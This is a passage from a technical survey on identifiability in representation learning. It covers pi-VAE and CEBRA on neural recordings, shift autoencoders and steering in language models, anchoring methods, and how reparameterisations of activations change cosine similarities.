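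Jiang's simulations closely matched the predictions for dimension and diversity, but not for error. The error should fall in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of samples, so a hundred times as much data should reduce it by 90%. The best exponent across 15 configurations was −0.0014, which would reduce it by only 0.6%. Jiang blames the optimiser and reports that the theory held under more favourable conditions. If Jiang is right, a researcher whose model has not recovered the latent variables may gain little from collecting more activations until training improves.

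## Auxiliary variables applied to recorded neurons and language models

In neural recordings, an activation is the vector of spike counts of many neurons in a short time window. Neuroscientists usually record an animal's behaviour along with its neurons, so they already have auxiliary variables. Researchers who study language models have to construct them, for example by writing pairs of sentences that differ in known ways. In both fields, the theorems apply to the recovered coordinates only if certain conditions hold, and these conditions are hard to check when nobody knows the true latent variables.

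### Reach directions and track positions

*Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE* (Zhou and Wei, 2020) adapts the identifiable VAE to spike counts. The auxiliary variable is a task variable, such as the direction of a monkey's reach. Given its value, the latent variables are independent and normally distributed. A neural network maps them to a firing rate for each neuron, and the spike counts follow Poisson distributions with those rates.

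Their theorem has the same main condition as the iVAE theorem and leaves the same freedom, a linear map of the sufficient statistics. The step that removes the noise needs a new argument because Poisson noise is not simply added to the rate. For a Poisson count x with rate r, the average of sˣ is exp(−(1 − s)r). The distribution of the counts therefore gives the average of exp(−tr) for every t between 0 and 1, and these averages determine the distribution of firing rates. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim about discrete data, but this argument works for Poisson counts.

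In the monkey experiment, Zhou and Wei fitted four latent variables to 192 neurons in the premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement. The monkey reached in eight directions, about 25 times each. The first two latent variables arranged the directions in roughly the same layout as the targets, and the other two followed the time course of the reach. An ordinary VAE mixed direction with time. The two models' latent variables looked quite different, but their average log-likelihoods on held-out data were close, at −123 and −123.4. A second recording session gave very similar results.

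The theorem does not guarantee these axes. If both the means and the variances change with the label, four latent variables require nine label values, and there were only eight directions. The two latent variables that followed the time course also responded only weakly to direction, and two unresponsive latent variables can rotate into each other. A researcher could reasonably interpret the plane spanned by the two time-course variables, but not each axis within it.

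The rat experiment comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Its model had two latent variables, which require five label values, and the labels were the rat's running direction and its position along a 1.6-metre track. The latent values formed two roughly parallel bands, one for each running direction, with position changing along the second axis. From 25 milliseconds of activity in 120 neurons, the model estimated the rat's position with a median error of 12 cm, compared with 15 cm for a standard model of each neuron's preferred position.

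Zhou and Wei acknowledge that the conditions are difficult to verify without knowing the ground truth. They reason that if the true latent variables are structured, a more identifiable model should give more interpretable results. Interpretable results are weak evidence that the individual axes are correct, because mixtures such as u and v can also look orderly.

### Agreement between runs and between rats

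*Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduces CEBRA, which trains an encoder without a decoder. The user can choose behaviour, time or both as the auxiliary variable.

Suppose a rat is 40 cm along the track and running left. The algorithm draws a change of position, say 5 cm, from those that occurred over a short interval in the recording. It finds the moment when the rat was running left and was closest to 45 cm. The neural activity at that moment is the positive sample, and activity at random moments provides the negative samples. The encoder learns to give the original activity a higher similarity score with the positive sample than with the negative samples. In the time-only version, the positive sample is the activity a fixed interval later, so the algorithm needs no behavioural labels.

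The theory is in Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), a preprint with the same title. Let p(y | x) be the distribution of positive samples for a reference sample x, and q(y | x) the distribution of negative samples. When the loss is at its minimum, the similarity score is

ψ(x, y) = log [p(y | x)/q(y | x)] + C(x)

where C does not depend on y. If the score is an inner product, subtracting the score of one fixed sample y₀ removes C. The argument for softmax readouts then applies, with the samples y in place of labels. Two fully trained runs on the same data therefore agree up to a linear map, provided that their embeddings (the encoder's outputs) vary in enough directions.

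Recovering the true latent variables requires stronger assumptions. The latent variables must be uniformly distributed, and the similarity score must match how they change between paired samples. Squared distance, for example, suits normally distributed changes. Even then, the theorem recovers them only up to an affine map. A more flexible score, with one trained function per latent variable, could recover individual axes under further conditions, but the main experiments used fixed scores, so CEBRA's axes in those experiments have no guaranteed meaning.

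To measure consistency between runs, Schneider and colleagues trained the encoder ten times and computed linear R² for all 90 ordered pairs of runs. They also compared four rats, each with 48 to 120 recorded neurons. Because neurons in one rat do not correspond to particular neurons in another, they divided the track into 100 bins for each running direction, averaged each rat's embedding within every bin, and predicted one rat's averages from another's.

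With behavioural labels, CEBRA was significantly more consistent across rats than pi-VAE, even an improved version whose encoder could use several time steps. The labels seem to account for some of this advantage. In the preprint's pairwise tests, the time-only version of CEBRA was not significantly more consistent than the improved pi-VAE with labels, or than t-SNE, a standard method for visualising data. Training one model on all the rats increased consistency further without making position decoding less accurate.

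Linear R² is unchanged by any invertible linear map, so a high value does not show that two rats share the same axes. The comparison between rats also averages out everything unrelated to position. It therefore tests only whether the models arrange positions in the same way, and the behavioural version had already trained each model to arrange its outputs by position.

### Do the labels create the structure?

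The theory behind CEBRA partly supports the objection that the experimenter's labels put the structure into the result. Schneider and colleagues prove that if the label is one of the variables that determine the neural activity, and the sampling and similarity score match, the embedding recovers the label up to an affine map and depends on nothing else. A smooth map of the track in the embedding is therefore evidence that the activity contains information about the rat's position, but the layout of the map comes from the labels.

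In the sentiment and formality example, the method recovers the mixture u if a researcher labels sentences by the sum z₁ + z₂, and v if another researcher labels them by the difference z₁ − z₂. Each embedding allows accurate decoding of its own labels, but neither result is evidence for preferring u and v to sentiment and formality.

Experimenters often train a second model on shuffled labels as a control. When Schneider and colleagues did this for the rat, the median error in position rose from 5.8 cm to 44.7 cm. The control shows that the encoder can't produce an accurate map from arbitrary labels, but both researchers in the sentence example would pass it.

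The shuffled control can also leave simpler explanations open. In *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, researchers fitted CEBRA to neurons involved in hunger. They scored the stages of a 30-second trial from 0 at the start to 5 at the end, with 1 when food became accessible and 4 at contact with it. The experimenters chose to space the scores equally, so equal spacing in the embedding would not be evidence about the neurons. The score also rises with time. Shuffling it breaks its relation to both elapsed time and behaviour, so a better result with the real scores could reflect either.

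Variables withheld from the model provide a better answer. Zhou and Wei subtracted from each of the rat's latent variables the value predicted from the labels. What remained of the first variable fluctuated at about 10 Hz, but what remained of the second had no peak at that frequency. The electrical field around the neurons, which the model had not received, also peaked at about 10 Hz in this rat, although this rhythm, called theta, is typically about 8 Hz. This is evidence about the axes as well as the information they contain, because a 45-degree rotation would have put the rhythm into both latent variables. But it comes from one rat, and a similar frequency does not prove that the latent variable and the field fluctuated in step.

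Without position labels, the time-only version of CEBRA still produced a ring, with one side for each running direction. A ring remains a ring under any smooth reparameterisation, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

Schneider and colleagues also compared brain areas in mice that watched the same film, using features of the film's frames as labels. Embeddings from two separate groups of neurons in the primary visual cortex agreed better with each other than with embeddings from other areas. All the models had the same labels, so the labels alone cannot explain this difference. But noisier information about the film in the other areas could explain it, even if all the areas arrange that information in the same way.

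Two studies trained pi-VAE with labels and then inferred the latent variables without them, with mixed results. Zhou and Wei found that the latent structure became more diffuse but stayed similar. Schneider and colleagues, using their modified version of pi-VAE, found a more entangled structure and concluded that the labels strongly shape the model's output.

An experimenter could also move along an axis and observe what changes. *BRAID* (2025), a paper on modelling neural dynamics, points out that CEBRA learns no model that maps an embedding back to neural activity. CEBRA therefore does not support such interventions directly. They are much easier in a language model, where researchers can edit both the text and the activations.

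### Shifts between paired sentences

Steering requires more than linear identifiability, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) demonstrates with a short calculation. Suppose the activation is Ac, where c lists the strengths of the concepts and each column of A is one concept's direction. If a method recovers these directions only up to an invertible matrix L, adding its k-th steering vector gives

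Ac + ALeₖ = A(c + Leₖ)

where eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The intervention therefore changes every concept with a non-zero entry in column k of L, as steering along a rotated axis did. If L only reorders and rescales the concepts, each column has one non-zero entry, and each steering vector changes one concept.

The paper notes that one way to find the inverse of L is to collect, for every concept, pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept, and it credits this requirement to a 2024 paper by Rajendran and co-authors. Such pairs are hard to write because making a sentence more positive, for instance, may also make it less formal. A sparse shift autoencoder, which is an SAE trained on the difference between the two activations in each pair, accepts pairs that differ in several concepts. The pairing serves as the auxiliary variable.

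Subtraction cancels everything the two inputs share, so if only a few concepts differ, the remaining code is sparse. Suppose there are three concepts with independent directions, and each pair of inputs differs in two of them. The differences then lie in three planes and, as with the active sets of an SAE, the line where two planes meet gives the direction of the concept they share. No pair has to differ in only one concept, but different pairs must differ in different combinations of concepts. If sentiment and formality always changed together, the differences would identify the plane they span but not the direction of each concept within it.

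The method's theorem guarantees recovery up to reordering and rescaling if concepts have linear effects on the activation and the shifts are sparse and varied enough. A researcher who knows which concepts changed in each pair can check the variety of the shifts, but whether the effects are linear depends on the network.

### Correlated concepts and the side effects of steering

In their study of sentences with known concepts, Mueller and colleagues also tested shift autoencoders and linear probes (classifiers trained on labelled activations). They sampled some combinations of concepts more often, such as positive sentiment with the science domain, and retrained each method at several levels of correlation to see whether it could separate correlated concepts.

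They first checked the assumption that concepts are linearly decodable. A probe for each concept value was accurate for that value and near chance for the other concepts. This supports one condition of the shift autoencoder's theorem but doesn't show that the activation is a linear function of the concepts.

An MCC was then computed from the feature that correlated best with each concept value. Probes scored highest until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. The scores of probes and of SpADE, an SAE that makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts, were stable up to a correlation of 0.5. Shift autoencoders scored best or nearly best among the unsupervised methods, and their MCC stayed stable even at a correlation of 1.

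Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. They correlated only one pair of values at a time, so a stable average over all the concepts at a correlation of 1 does not prove that the method separated that pair.

They then steered the models by setting the feature best correlated with each concept value to five times its maximum activation. They used probes on the last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept. They defined selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in the other concepts, so higher is better. The table gives the mean score, with the best single score in brackets.

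| Method | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU SAE | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK SAE | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK SAE | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift autoencoder | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift autoencoder | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A score of 0.29 means the side effects total about 3.4 times the intended effect. This total covers seven to nine values of the other concepts, so the average side effect is a little under half the size of the intended one. More correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective. The shift autoencoder, despite its high MCC and theorem, had a lower mean selectivity than the TopK SAE in all four comparisons.

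Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of features together. The combined effect nearly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. The matrix L would produce additive side effects like these if the features had recovered the concepts only up to a linear map.

Other explanations are possible, however. The theorem for shift autoencoders concerns the directions of concepts at one layer, and later layers could mix concepts that are separate there. Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control its use in the output. Setting a feature to five times its maximum also moves the activation well outside its normal range, so weaker steering might be more selective. The experiment covered only four categorical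 concepts and two fairly small models.

They conclude that correlations between features and concepts are not enough to predict what steering will do. For concepts chosen in advance, they recommend supervised methods such as probes.

### Interventions and unseen conditions

Interventions can also help to determine the coordinates in the first place, if the auxiliary variable records which intervention the researcher applied. In their concept modulation models, Yi and colleagues treat interventions, environments and labels alike, as values of an attribute a that serves as the auxiliary variable. Their main tool is the attribute potential, which compares the distribution of the latent variables c under a with their distribution under a reference attribute a₀:

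log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

The potential for letters, with news as the reference, is the log-ratio from the genre example, (3/8)z₂² − log 2. Yi and colleagues prove that if two models agree on the data for every observed attribute, the change of coordinates between them preserves all the observed potentials. An intervention that changes only the spread of formality has the same potential as letters, so it singles out the formality axis in the same way.

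Randomly assigned interventions have an advantage over labels that depend on the text, such as the editor's score. If the researcher chooses at random which sentences to rewrite, the choice can't depend on their sentiment or formality. The rewriting itself may still change several concepts.

The theorem does not cover some interventions, because it requires every attribute to give positive probability density to almost the whole latent space. Rewriting sentences so that their formality varies more can meet this condition, but setting sentiment to exactly the same value in every sentence does not.

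A researcher who adds a vector to the activation knows how the activation changes, but would need the decoder to work out how the concepts change. In the two-unit layer, adding (3, 3) raises both sentiment and formality by 1. Recording this as an intervention on one concept would build the wrong axis into the model.

Yi and colleagues also ask when the observed attributes determine the data for an unobserved one. Two models that agree on the observed attributes also agree on a new one exactly when the change of coordinates between them preserves the new potential too. Suppose sentiment and formality both have variance 4 in a fourth genre, opinion columns. The potential is then

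(3/8)z₁² + (3/8)z₂² − 2 log 2

which is the sum of the potentials for letters and reviews. If the researcher assumes that opinion columns combine the effects of those two genres in this way, every model that fits the first three genres perfectly makes the same prediction for the fourth. The researcher can leave opinion columns out of the training data and then test the prediction, which is a fairer test than decoding the labels used in training.

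A successful prediction supports the assumption about how the genres combine, but it does not necessarily determine one set of axes. If the genres changed only the means of sentiment and formality, a model that used the mixtures u and v instead would predict the fourth genre equally well.

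## Anchors: tying coordinates to chosen points, features or concepts

An auxiliary variable constrains how the latent variables are distributed. A researcher can also tie a latent coordinate directly to something known, called an anchor. The word has several meanings, and each kind of anchor removes a different part of the gauge freedom. An anchor point is an input whose latent position the researcher fixes or uses as a reference. An anchor feature is an observed variable, such as one unit of a layer, that depends on a single latent variable. An anchored prior centres a latent variable on a measured quantity, and an anchored concept gets its own direction during training.

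### Anchor points

Suppose two charts of the sentiment and formality space differ by an affine map, h(z) = Bz + c. In both charts, the researcher places a neutral sentence at (0, 0), a positive one at (1, 0) and a formal one at (0, 1). Since h maps (0, 0) to itself, c is 0. B must then leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so B is the identity and the charts are the same.

In d dimensions, this takes d + 1 points z₀, …, z_d in general position, meaning that the differences zᵢ − z₀ are linearly independent. Subtracting h(z₀) = z₀ from h(zᵢ) = zᵢ gives

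B(zᵢ − z₀) = zᵢ − z₀

so B leaves d independent vectors unchanged and must be the identity. Fewer points are not enough. With only the neutral and positive sentences, the researcher could still use the coordinates (z₁ + az₂, bz₂) for any a and any non-zero b. If only rigid motions remain, as in a GPLVM with one fixed length-scale, d points leave at most a reflection.

No finite set of points, however, determines a smooth map. For example, we can rotate each point about the origin by an angle of (π/6)(r² − 1), where r is its distance from the origin. The angle is zero at distance 1, so the three anchor sentences stay where they are. Like the earlier twist, this map preserves the standard normal prior, and a flexible decoder can compensate for it. But it moves (2, 0) to (0, 2), so a sentence twice as positive as the positive anchor becomes neutral and very formal. Adding an anchor at distance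 2 would rule out this particular map, but multiplying the angle by r² − 4 gives another that leaves all four anchors in place. The same method works for any finite number of anchors.

A relative representation instead uses a set of anchor inputs as references, replacing each input's latent vector with its cosine similarities to the anchors' latent vectors. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the latent space leaves these similarities unchanged, so two training runs whose latent spaces differ only in these ways give the same relative representation. A general linear map can change them. For example, with anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (1, 1) has similarities of 0.71 and 0.71, but doubling the first axis of the latent space changes them to 0.89 and 0.45. Each new coordinate measures similarity to an anchor, which is not the same as measuring a factor.

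### Anchor features

An anchor feature, which is an observed feature that depends on only one latent variable, constrains the latent space at every input. In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) use anchor features to identify the latent variables of a nonlinear model without an auxiliary variable and without assuming that the latent variables are independent. In their model, a mask for each observed feature selects the latent variables that can affect it. They assume that every latent variable has at least two anchor features that depend on it in the same way.

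Suppose first that the researcher knows which features are anchors, and that unit j is an anchor for sentiment. Given the latent variables, its activation is normal with mean fⱼ(z₁) and variance σⱼ². If a second model has the same likelihood for every possible activation, the two variances must be equal, and so must the two means:

fⱼ(z₁) = fⱼ′(z₁′)

If fⱼ′ has an inverse, applying that inverse to both sides of the equation gives z₁′ as a function of z₁ alone. z₁′ therefore cannot depend on formality, which rules out both the rotation and the twist. An anchor for formality likewise makes z₂′ a function of z₂ alone. Each coordinate's origin, scale, sign and warp remain unknown.

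Moran and colleagues extend this result to functions without an inverse, but the extension fails if the function is flat over some range. For example, the ReLU units max(0, z₁) and max(0, z₂) are both zero whenever sentiment and formality are negative. Any warp confined to that region leaves both anchors unchanged, and the other units' decoders can compensate for it.

This part of the proof needs only one anchor per latent variable. A second anchor for each variable lets us find the anchors from the covariance matrix of the data. Suppose sentiment (z₁) and formality (z₂) have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and a layer has five units without noise. Two units equal z₁, two equal z₂, and the fifth equals (z₁ + z₂)/2. A sentiment unit has a covariance of 1 with the other sentiment unit, 0.8 with the mixed unit and 0.6 with the formality units. Each anchor therefore has its largest covariance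 with its partner, the other anchor for the same variable. The mixed unit has no such partner, because each anchor has a larger covariance with its own partner than with the mixed unit.

The method also requires that mixed units not respond too strongly. If the fifth unit equalled z₁ + z₂, its covariance with a sentiment unit would be 1.6, and it would look like the closest match. In addition, each factor's variance must exceed its covariance with any other factor. Moran and colleagues give the example of news articles in which sport and politics always occur together, so that anchor words for the two topics would be indistinguishable. Their proof replaces the decoder with a linear approximation around the average latent values, so the result is less convincing for strongly curved decoders.

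They tested the idea on 1,000 simulated data points with two factors, again correlated at 0.6, and seven features, including z₁, 2z₁, 4z₂, 5z₂ and the product 7z₁z₂. Their sparse VAE started with five latent variables, switched off three and recovered both factors, while an ordinary VAE recovered only the second fairly well. The features in each pair, z₁ and 2z₁ or 4z₂ and 5z₂, respond differently to their factor, so the method can work even when the assumption of identical responses fails. In further simulations, its disentanglement score fell only when the correlation exceeded 0.4, and it stayed above the ordinary VAE's.

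A network's units keep their identity from one input to the next, so they meet one of the model's requirements better than pixels do. The model also assumes that some units respond to a single factor, which is much less plausible because most units respond to several. The covariance test cannot confirm this assumption. If two units responded only to the mixture u and two others only to the mixture v, all four would pass as anchors, and the model would return u and v as the factors. Training also takes a lot of compute, because each step runs the decoder once per unit, or 4,096 times for a layer of 4,096 units.

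### Anchored priors

When researchers have measured a property of every input, they can require a latent variable to follow it. The identifiable VAE learns how the latent distribution depends on an auxiliary variable, whereas an anchored prior specifies the relationship in advance. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *Disentangled Deep Priors for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, describe such a model, the Aux-VAE, which Ganguli and other co-authors had introduced in 2025. It divides the latent variables into a guided group, one for each measured quantity u, and a residual group:

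guided: zⱼ ~ N(uⱼ, τ²)  
residual: zⱼ ~ N(0, 1)

Their experiments used τ = 0.1 and scaled u to unit variance. If u contains ratings of sentiment and formality, rotating the two guided coordinates by 45 degrees raises the average penalty for departing from the prior by about 59 per input, before weighting. The prior therefore fixes the origin, scale, sign, rotation and warp of the guided coordinates to within a small tolerance.

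Further penalties encourage each guided coordinate to correlate only with its own measured quantity, and the residual coordinates to correlate with none. If the measured quantities are correlated with each other, a guided coordinate cannot correlate with only one of them. The residual coordinates can still rotate among themselves, as can latent variables that do not respond to an auxiliary variable.

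Ganguli and Constantinescu used the model to infer physical fields from temperature readings. In one simulated problem, they inferred the conductivity of a square region from 34 noisy readings, using four guided and 48 residual latent variables. All four true parameters lay within their 95% credible intervals. But for three of them, the estimate and its uncertainty were almost the same as the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution over the training range, so the readings added very little information about them. In a second problem, 202 readings narrowed down the position and width of a heat source, but not its strength.

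The separation between guided and residual coordinates was also incomplete. In the conductivity problem, their correlations averaged 0.03 in absolute value across the posterior samples, but the largest was 0.57. Ganguli and Constantinescu state that the method only aligns coordinates with the quantities the user supplies and does not discover the correct factors. If the user omits an important factor, the residual coordinates have to account for it.

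### Anchoring a colour during training

Researchers can also anchor a concept in the network itself. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes a small autoencoder that compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four latent numbers and reconstructs the colour from them. The training loss pulled colours labelled "red" towards a chosen point and vivid colours into the plane of the first two dimensions. It also pushed latent vectors apart and towards length 1. The labels were deliberately noisy, so even pure red got its label only about half the time.

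Red ended up where the researchers had anchored it, and the vivid colours formed a colour wheel around the plane. Vectors of length 1 in a plane always lie on a circle, so two of the penalties almost guarantee that shape, although the researchers stress that they never told the model to arrange the hues in a circle. The order of the hues is better evidence of structure in the data. That order is fixed only up to a reflection, because the anchor for red does not determine whether green or blue comes next clockwise.

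In the project's later paper, *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) measured how well an anchor supports interventions. They trained 60 autoencoders per experiment with different seeds, scaled every latent vector ẑ to length 1, and gave red the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0). For each labelled example, the loss included a multiple of 1 − ẑ · v, which is zero when ẑ = v. Only about 83 of 96,064 training samples had the "red" label.

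To suppress red, they subtracted the component along its direction:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v

The mean squared error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.284, close to the 0.25 they expected if the decoder produced mid-grey. The errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white did not measurably change. The result for cyan is surprising, because cyan lies opposite red and the formula removes negative components too. They may have applied the formula only on red's side of the axis.

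They also tried to delete red permanently by setting the weights into and out of the first latent dimension to zero. This raised the error by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan, which used the negative half of the same axis. So an anchor can give a concept a known direction without preventing other concepts from using it. In a second design with five latent dimensions, they added penalties that pushed all colours away from red's dimension. Deleting that dimension then raised red's error to 0.343 and left the other tested colours, including cyan, unchanged.

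All 60 runs of each design produced the intended geometry, which is good evidence that the anchor works reliably for colours. The error figures are less representative because each comes from a single model that Fraser and Wielopolski chose partly for its selectivity. They measured selectivity by how well similarity to red predicted the error after the intervention (R²). Across runs, R² was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression in the first design and 0.86 ± 0.15 for deletion in the second.

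They have not tested the method on transformers, where labels are more subjective and a concept's meaning depends on context. They also expect many anchors could compete during training. A single anchor removes little of the freedom in a large layer. Rotations of a 4,096-dimensional space have about 8.4 million free parameters, and fixing one direction removes 4,095 of them.

| Anchor | Origin | Scale | Sign | Rotation | Nonlinear warp |
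|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d + 1 points with fixed positions, affine freedom | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Absent by assumption |
| Any finite set of points, smooth freedom | Fixed only at the anchors | Free | Free | Free away from the anchors | Free between the anchors |
| Points as references | Affects the similarities | Overall scale cancels | Cancels | Cancels | Affects the similarities |
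| Invertible anchor feature for every latent variable | Free | Free | Free | Fixed, except for order | Free within each axis, but cannot mix axes |
| Anchored prior, guided coordinates | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, within the tolerance |
| One concept direction, vectors of length 1 | Fixed by the length constraint | Fixed by the length constraint | Fixed for that direction | Free among the other directions | Free |

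### Combining anchors

Wei (2026) proposes a common description of all these methods in *Anchor–Stabilizer Theory for Identifiable Representation Learning*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Wei uses "anchor" more broadly, for any extra information or structure that reduces gauge freedom, including auxiliary variables, sparse decoders and interventions.

Let G₀ be the set of reparameterisations that leave the distribution of the activations unchanged. The stabiliser of an anchor A, written G_A, contains the members of G₀ that also preserve the anchored structure, so it is the residual ambiguity. A model is identifiable up to a class of transformations exactly when its stabiliser lies within that class, apart from transformations that leave the model's parameters unchanged. A transformation survives two anchors only if it preserves both, so the stabilisers combine by intersection:

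G_{A and B} = G_A ∩ G_B

This extends the reasoning behind the earlier intersection theorem, which combined the restrictions from the prior and the decoder. Two assumptions can fix the coordinates together even when neither does so alone. The three anchor sentences alone allow some twists, and a linear decoder alone allows rotations. Together they allow only the identity, because no other affine map keeps all three sentences in place.

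Wei also considers anchors measured with error. If the error is at most ε, the data exclude any transformation that would change the anchored structure by more than 2ε. For example, a rotation by an angle α moves an anchor at distance 1 from the origin by 2 sin(α/2). If the error is at most 0.1, the data therefore exclude rotations of more than 11.5 degrees. With the same error and an anchor at distance 3, the limit is 3.8 degrees.

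Most of the proofs follow directly from the definitions, so the theory is mainly a way to organise existing results. Researchers still have to work out each stabiliser, and a small stabiliser does not show that the anchor is correct. Wei warns that a strong but invalid anchor may stabilise the wrong representation. For example, a latent variable centred on the editor's score described earlier would follow the mixture u on every run, even if the researcher called it "sentiment".

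### Conventions and claims

Some anchors are conventions, which cannot be wrong because they only select one of several equivalent descriptions. Examples are requiring a latent variable to have unit variance, or to be higher for praise than for criticism. An anchor is a convention if any fitted model can satisfy it through a change of coordinates that was already allowed. Otherwise it is an assumption about the network, which may be false.

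With a linear decoder and no fixed prior, the positions of the three anchor sentences are a convention, because an affine map can move any three points that are not on one line to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Placing a fourth sentence, both positive and formal, at (1, 1) is a testable claim. In the two-unit layer, the neutral, positive and formal sentences have activations (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2), so if the claim is true, the fourth must have (3, 3). If the researcher observes (3, 2) and noise cannot explain the difference, the claim is false. With a flexible decoder and no fixed prior, even the fourth position is a convention, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible map can move any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size.

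The name of an axis can be wrong even when its position is a convention. If the positive anchor sentence is also less formal than the neutral one, the axis through them mixes sentiment with informality. Calling it "sentiment" is then wrong whichever coordinates we choose.

Using anchor features makes an empirical claim, because it requires particular units to depend on a single factor. An anchored prior combines a definition with an empirical claim. For example, the researcher may define the first coordinate as the sentiment rating, but whether the activations contain enough information to predict that rating is an empirical question.

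### Is an anchored coordinate discovered or made?

Anchoring a model of a finished network changes only the description of that network. A good fit shows that the activations carry the chosen quantity, but not that the network uses it as a separate variable. Anchoring during training, however, changes the network itself. Fraser and Wielopolski's anchor gave their autoencoders a real red direction, which someone unaware of the anchor could have found by experiment. That direction does not show how an autoencoder trained without the anchor would represent red.

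Alignment with the anchor is weak evidence that the network relies on it, because the training loss rewards alignment directly. Removing the direction and measuring the effect gives better evidence. In the colour autoencoder, all information passes through four or five numbers, so deleting one is a strict test. A transformer has many more dimensions and could keep a second copy of the concept elsewhere. Fraser and Wielopolski raise the related concern that information might bypass the anchor through the residual connections, which carry activations past a layer. A monitor that reads only the anchored direction would miss a concept that bypassed it.

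## Freedom in the network's own activations, and measurements that survive it

Anchors and auxiliary variables can fix the coordinates of a model fitted to a layer's activations, but the network has a freedom of its own, which changes the activations themselves. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix D, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹. The next layer then receives the same values as before, because

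(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

Distances and angles between a network's activations can change even when the function it computes stays the same. Suppose two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.71. If we triple the second coordinate and divide the next layer's weights on it by 3, the activations become (1, 0) and (1, 3), and the cosine similarity falls to 0.32. A researcher who uses cosine similarity to judge whether a network treats two inputs alike could therefore reach different conclusions about two networks that make identical predictions.

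As with a GPLVM, stretching the activations can also change an SAE fitted to them. In terms of the original activations, an SAE trained to reconstruct Dh minimises

(h − ĥ)ᵀDᵀD(h − ĥ)

where ĥ is the reconstruction. After the tripling, an error in the second coordinate counts nine times as much, so the SAE may learn different atoms.

### Same predictions, different neighbours

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measured the effect in two small image classifiers by inserting an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and compensating for it in the final weights. In a network trained on handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average change was 0.05.

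Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists averaged 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten give 0.72 when they share about 8.4 members, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, not about 28% as Cain infers.

The size of the effect depends on how unevenly the matrix stretches the space. The matrix's condition number is its largest stretch divided by its smallest. At a condition number of 1, the matrix only rotates, reflects or uniformly scales the activations, so all cosines stay the same. At a condition number of 20, the average cosine in the CIFAR-10 network changed by 0.08, and 37% of inputs had a different nearest neighbour.

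One remedy is whitening, which multiplies the activations by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. If the two coordinates in the example are uncorrelated and have variance 1, whitening doesn't change them. After the tripling, the second has variance 9, so whitening divides it by 3 and the cosine returns to 0.71. Whitening also restores the cosine for any other invertible D, because the whitened activations before and after D differ by at most a rotation or reflection, which preserves cosines.

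However, whitening is a convention, and the cosines it gives depend on which inputs the researcher collected. It also gives every direction equal variance. In the digits network, the variances along the principal axes ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the axis with the least variance about 49 times as much as the axis with the most. If the low-variance directions contain mostly noise, whitening amplifies that noise.

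### Training and the choice of coordinates

One could object that a trained network's weights are given and nobody multiplies its activations by D, so the cosine between two activations is a fact about that network. Training also favours some sets of weights over others that compute the same function. Suppose the incoming and outgoing weights of a unit each have a sum of squares of 1. Tripling the unit's activation and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 to compensate raises the total from 2 to 9.1, which weight decay penalises. But a rotation between two linear layers leaves the total unchanged, so weight decay cannot fix the orientation of the axes.

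The objection is strongest for networks fine-tuned from the same base model. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, matched the coordinates of language models by correlating their activations. Models with a shared base kept 96% to 100% of their coordinates in the same positions. For Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were pretrained separately, only 15 of 1,536 coordinates had the same partner and sign across four different sets of text.

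Sweeney also predicted one Qwen model's activations from the other's on held-out text. The best reordering of coordinates with sign changes had an R² of −0.72, worse than always predicting the mean. A rotation reached 0.15 and a general linear map 0.47. The name "coordinate 17" can therefore be useful within one family of fine-tuned models, but that coordinate usually has no counterpart in a model trained separately.

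### What ReLU and normalisation permit

A second objection is that most layers do not allow an arbitrary D. Cain's construction inserts a matrix after the layer computes its activations, which generally changes the architecture. If the original architecture has to produce Dh with different weights, the transformation must pass through the layer's nonlinearity.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible matrices A have a matching matrix B such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, where σ is a given nonlinearity. If σ is the identity, every invertible A does. For ReLU, A can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number.

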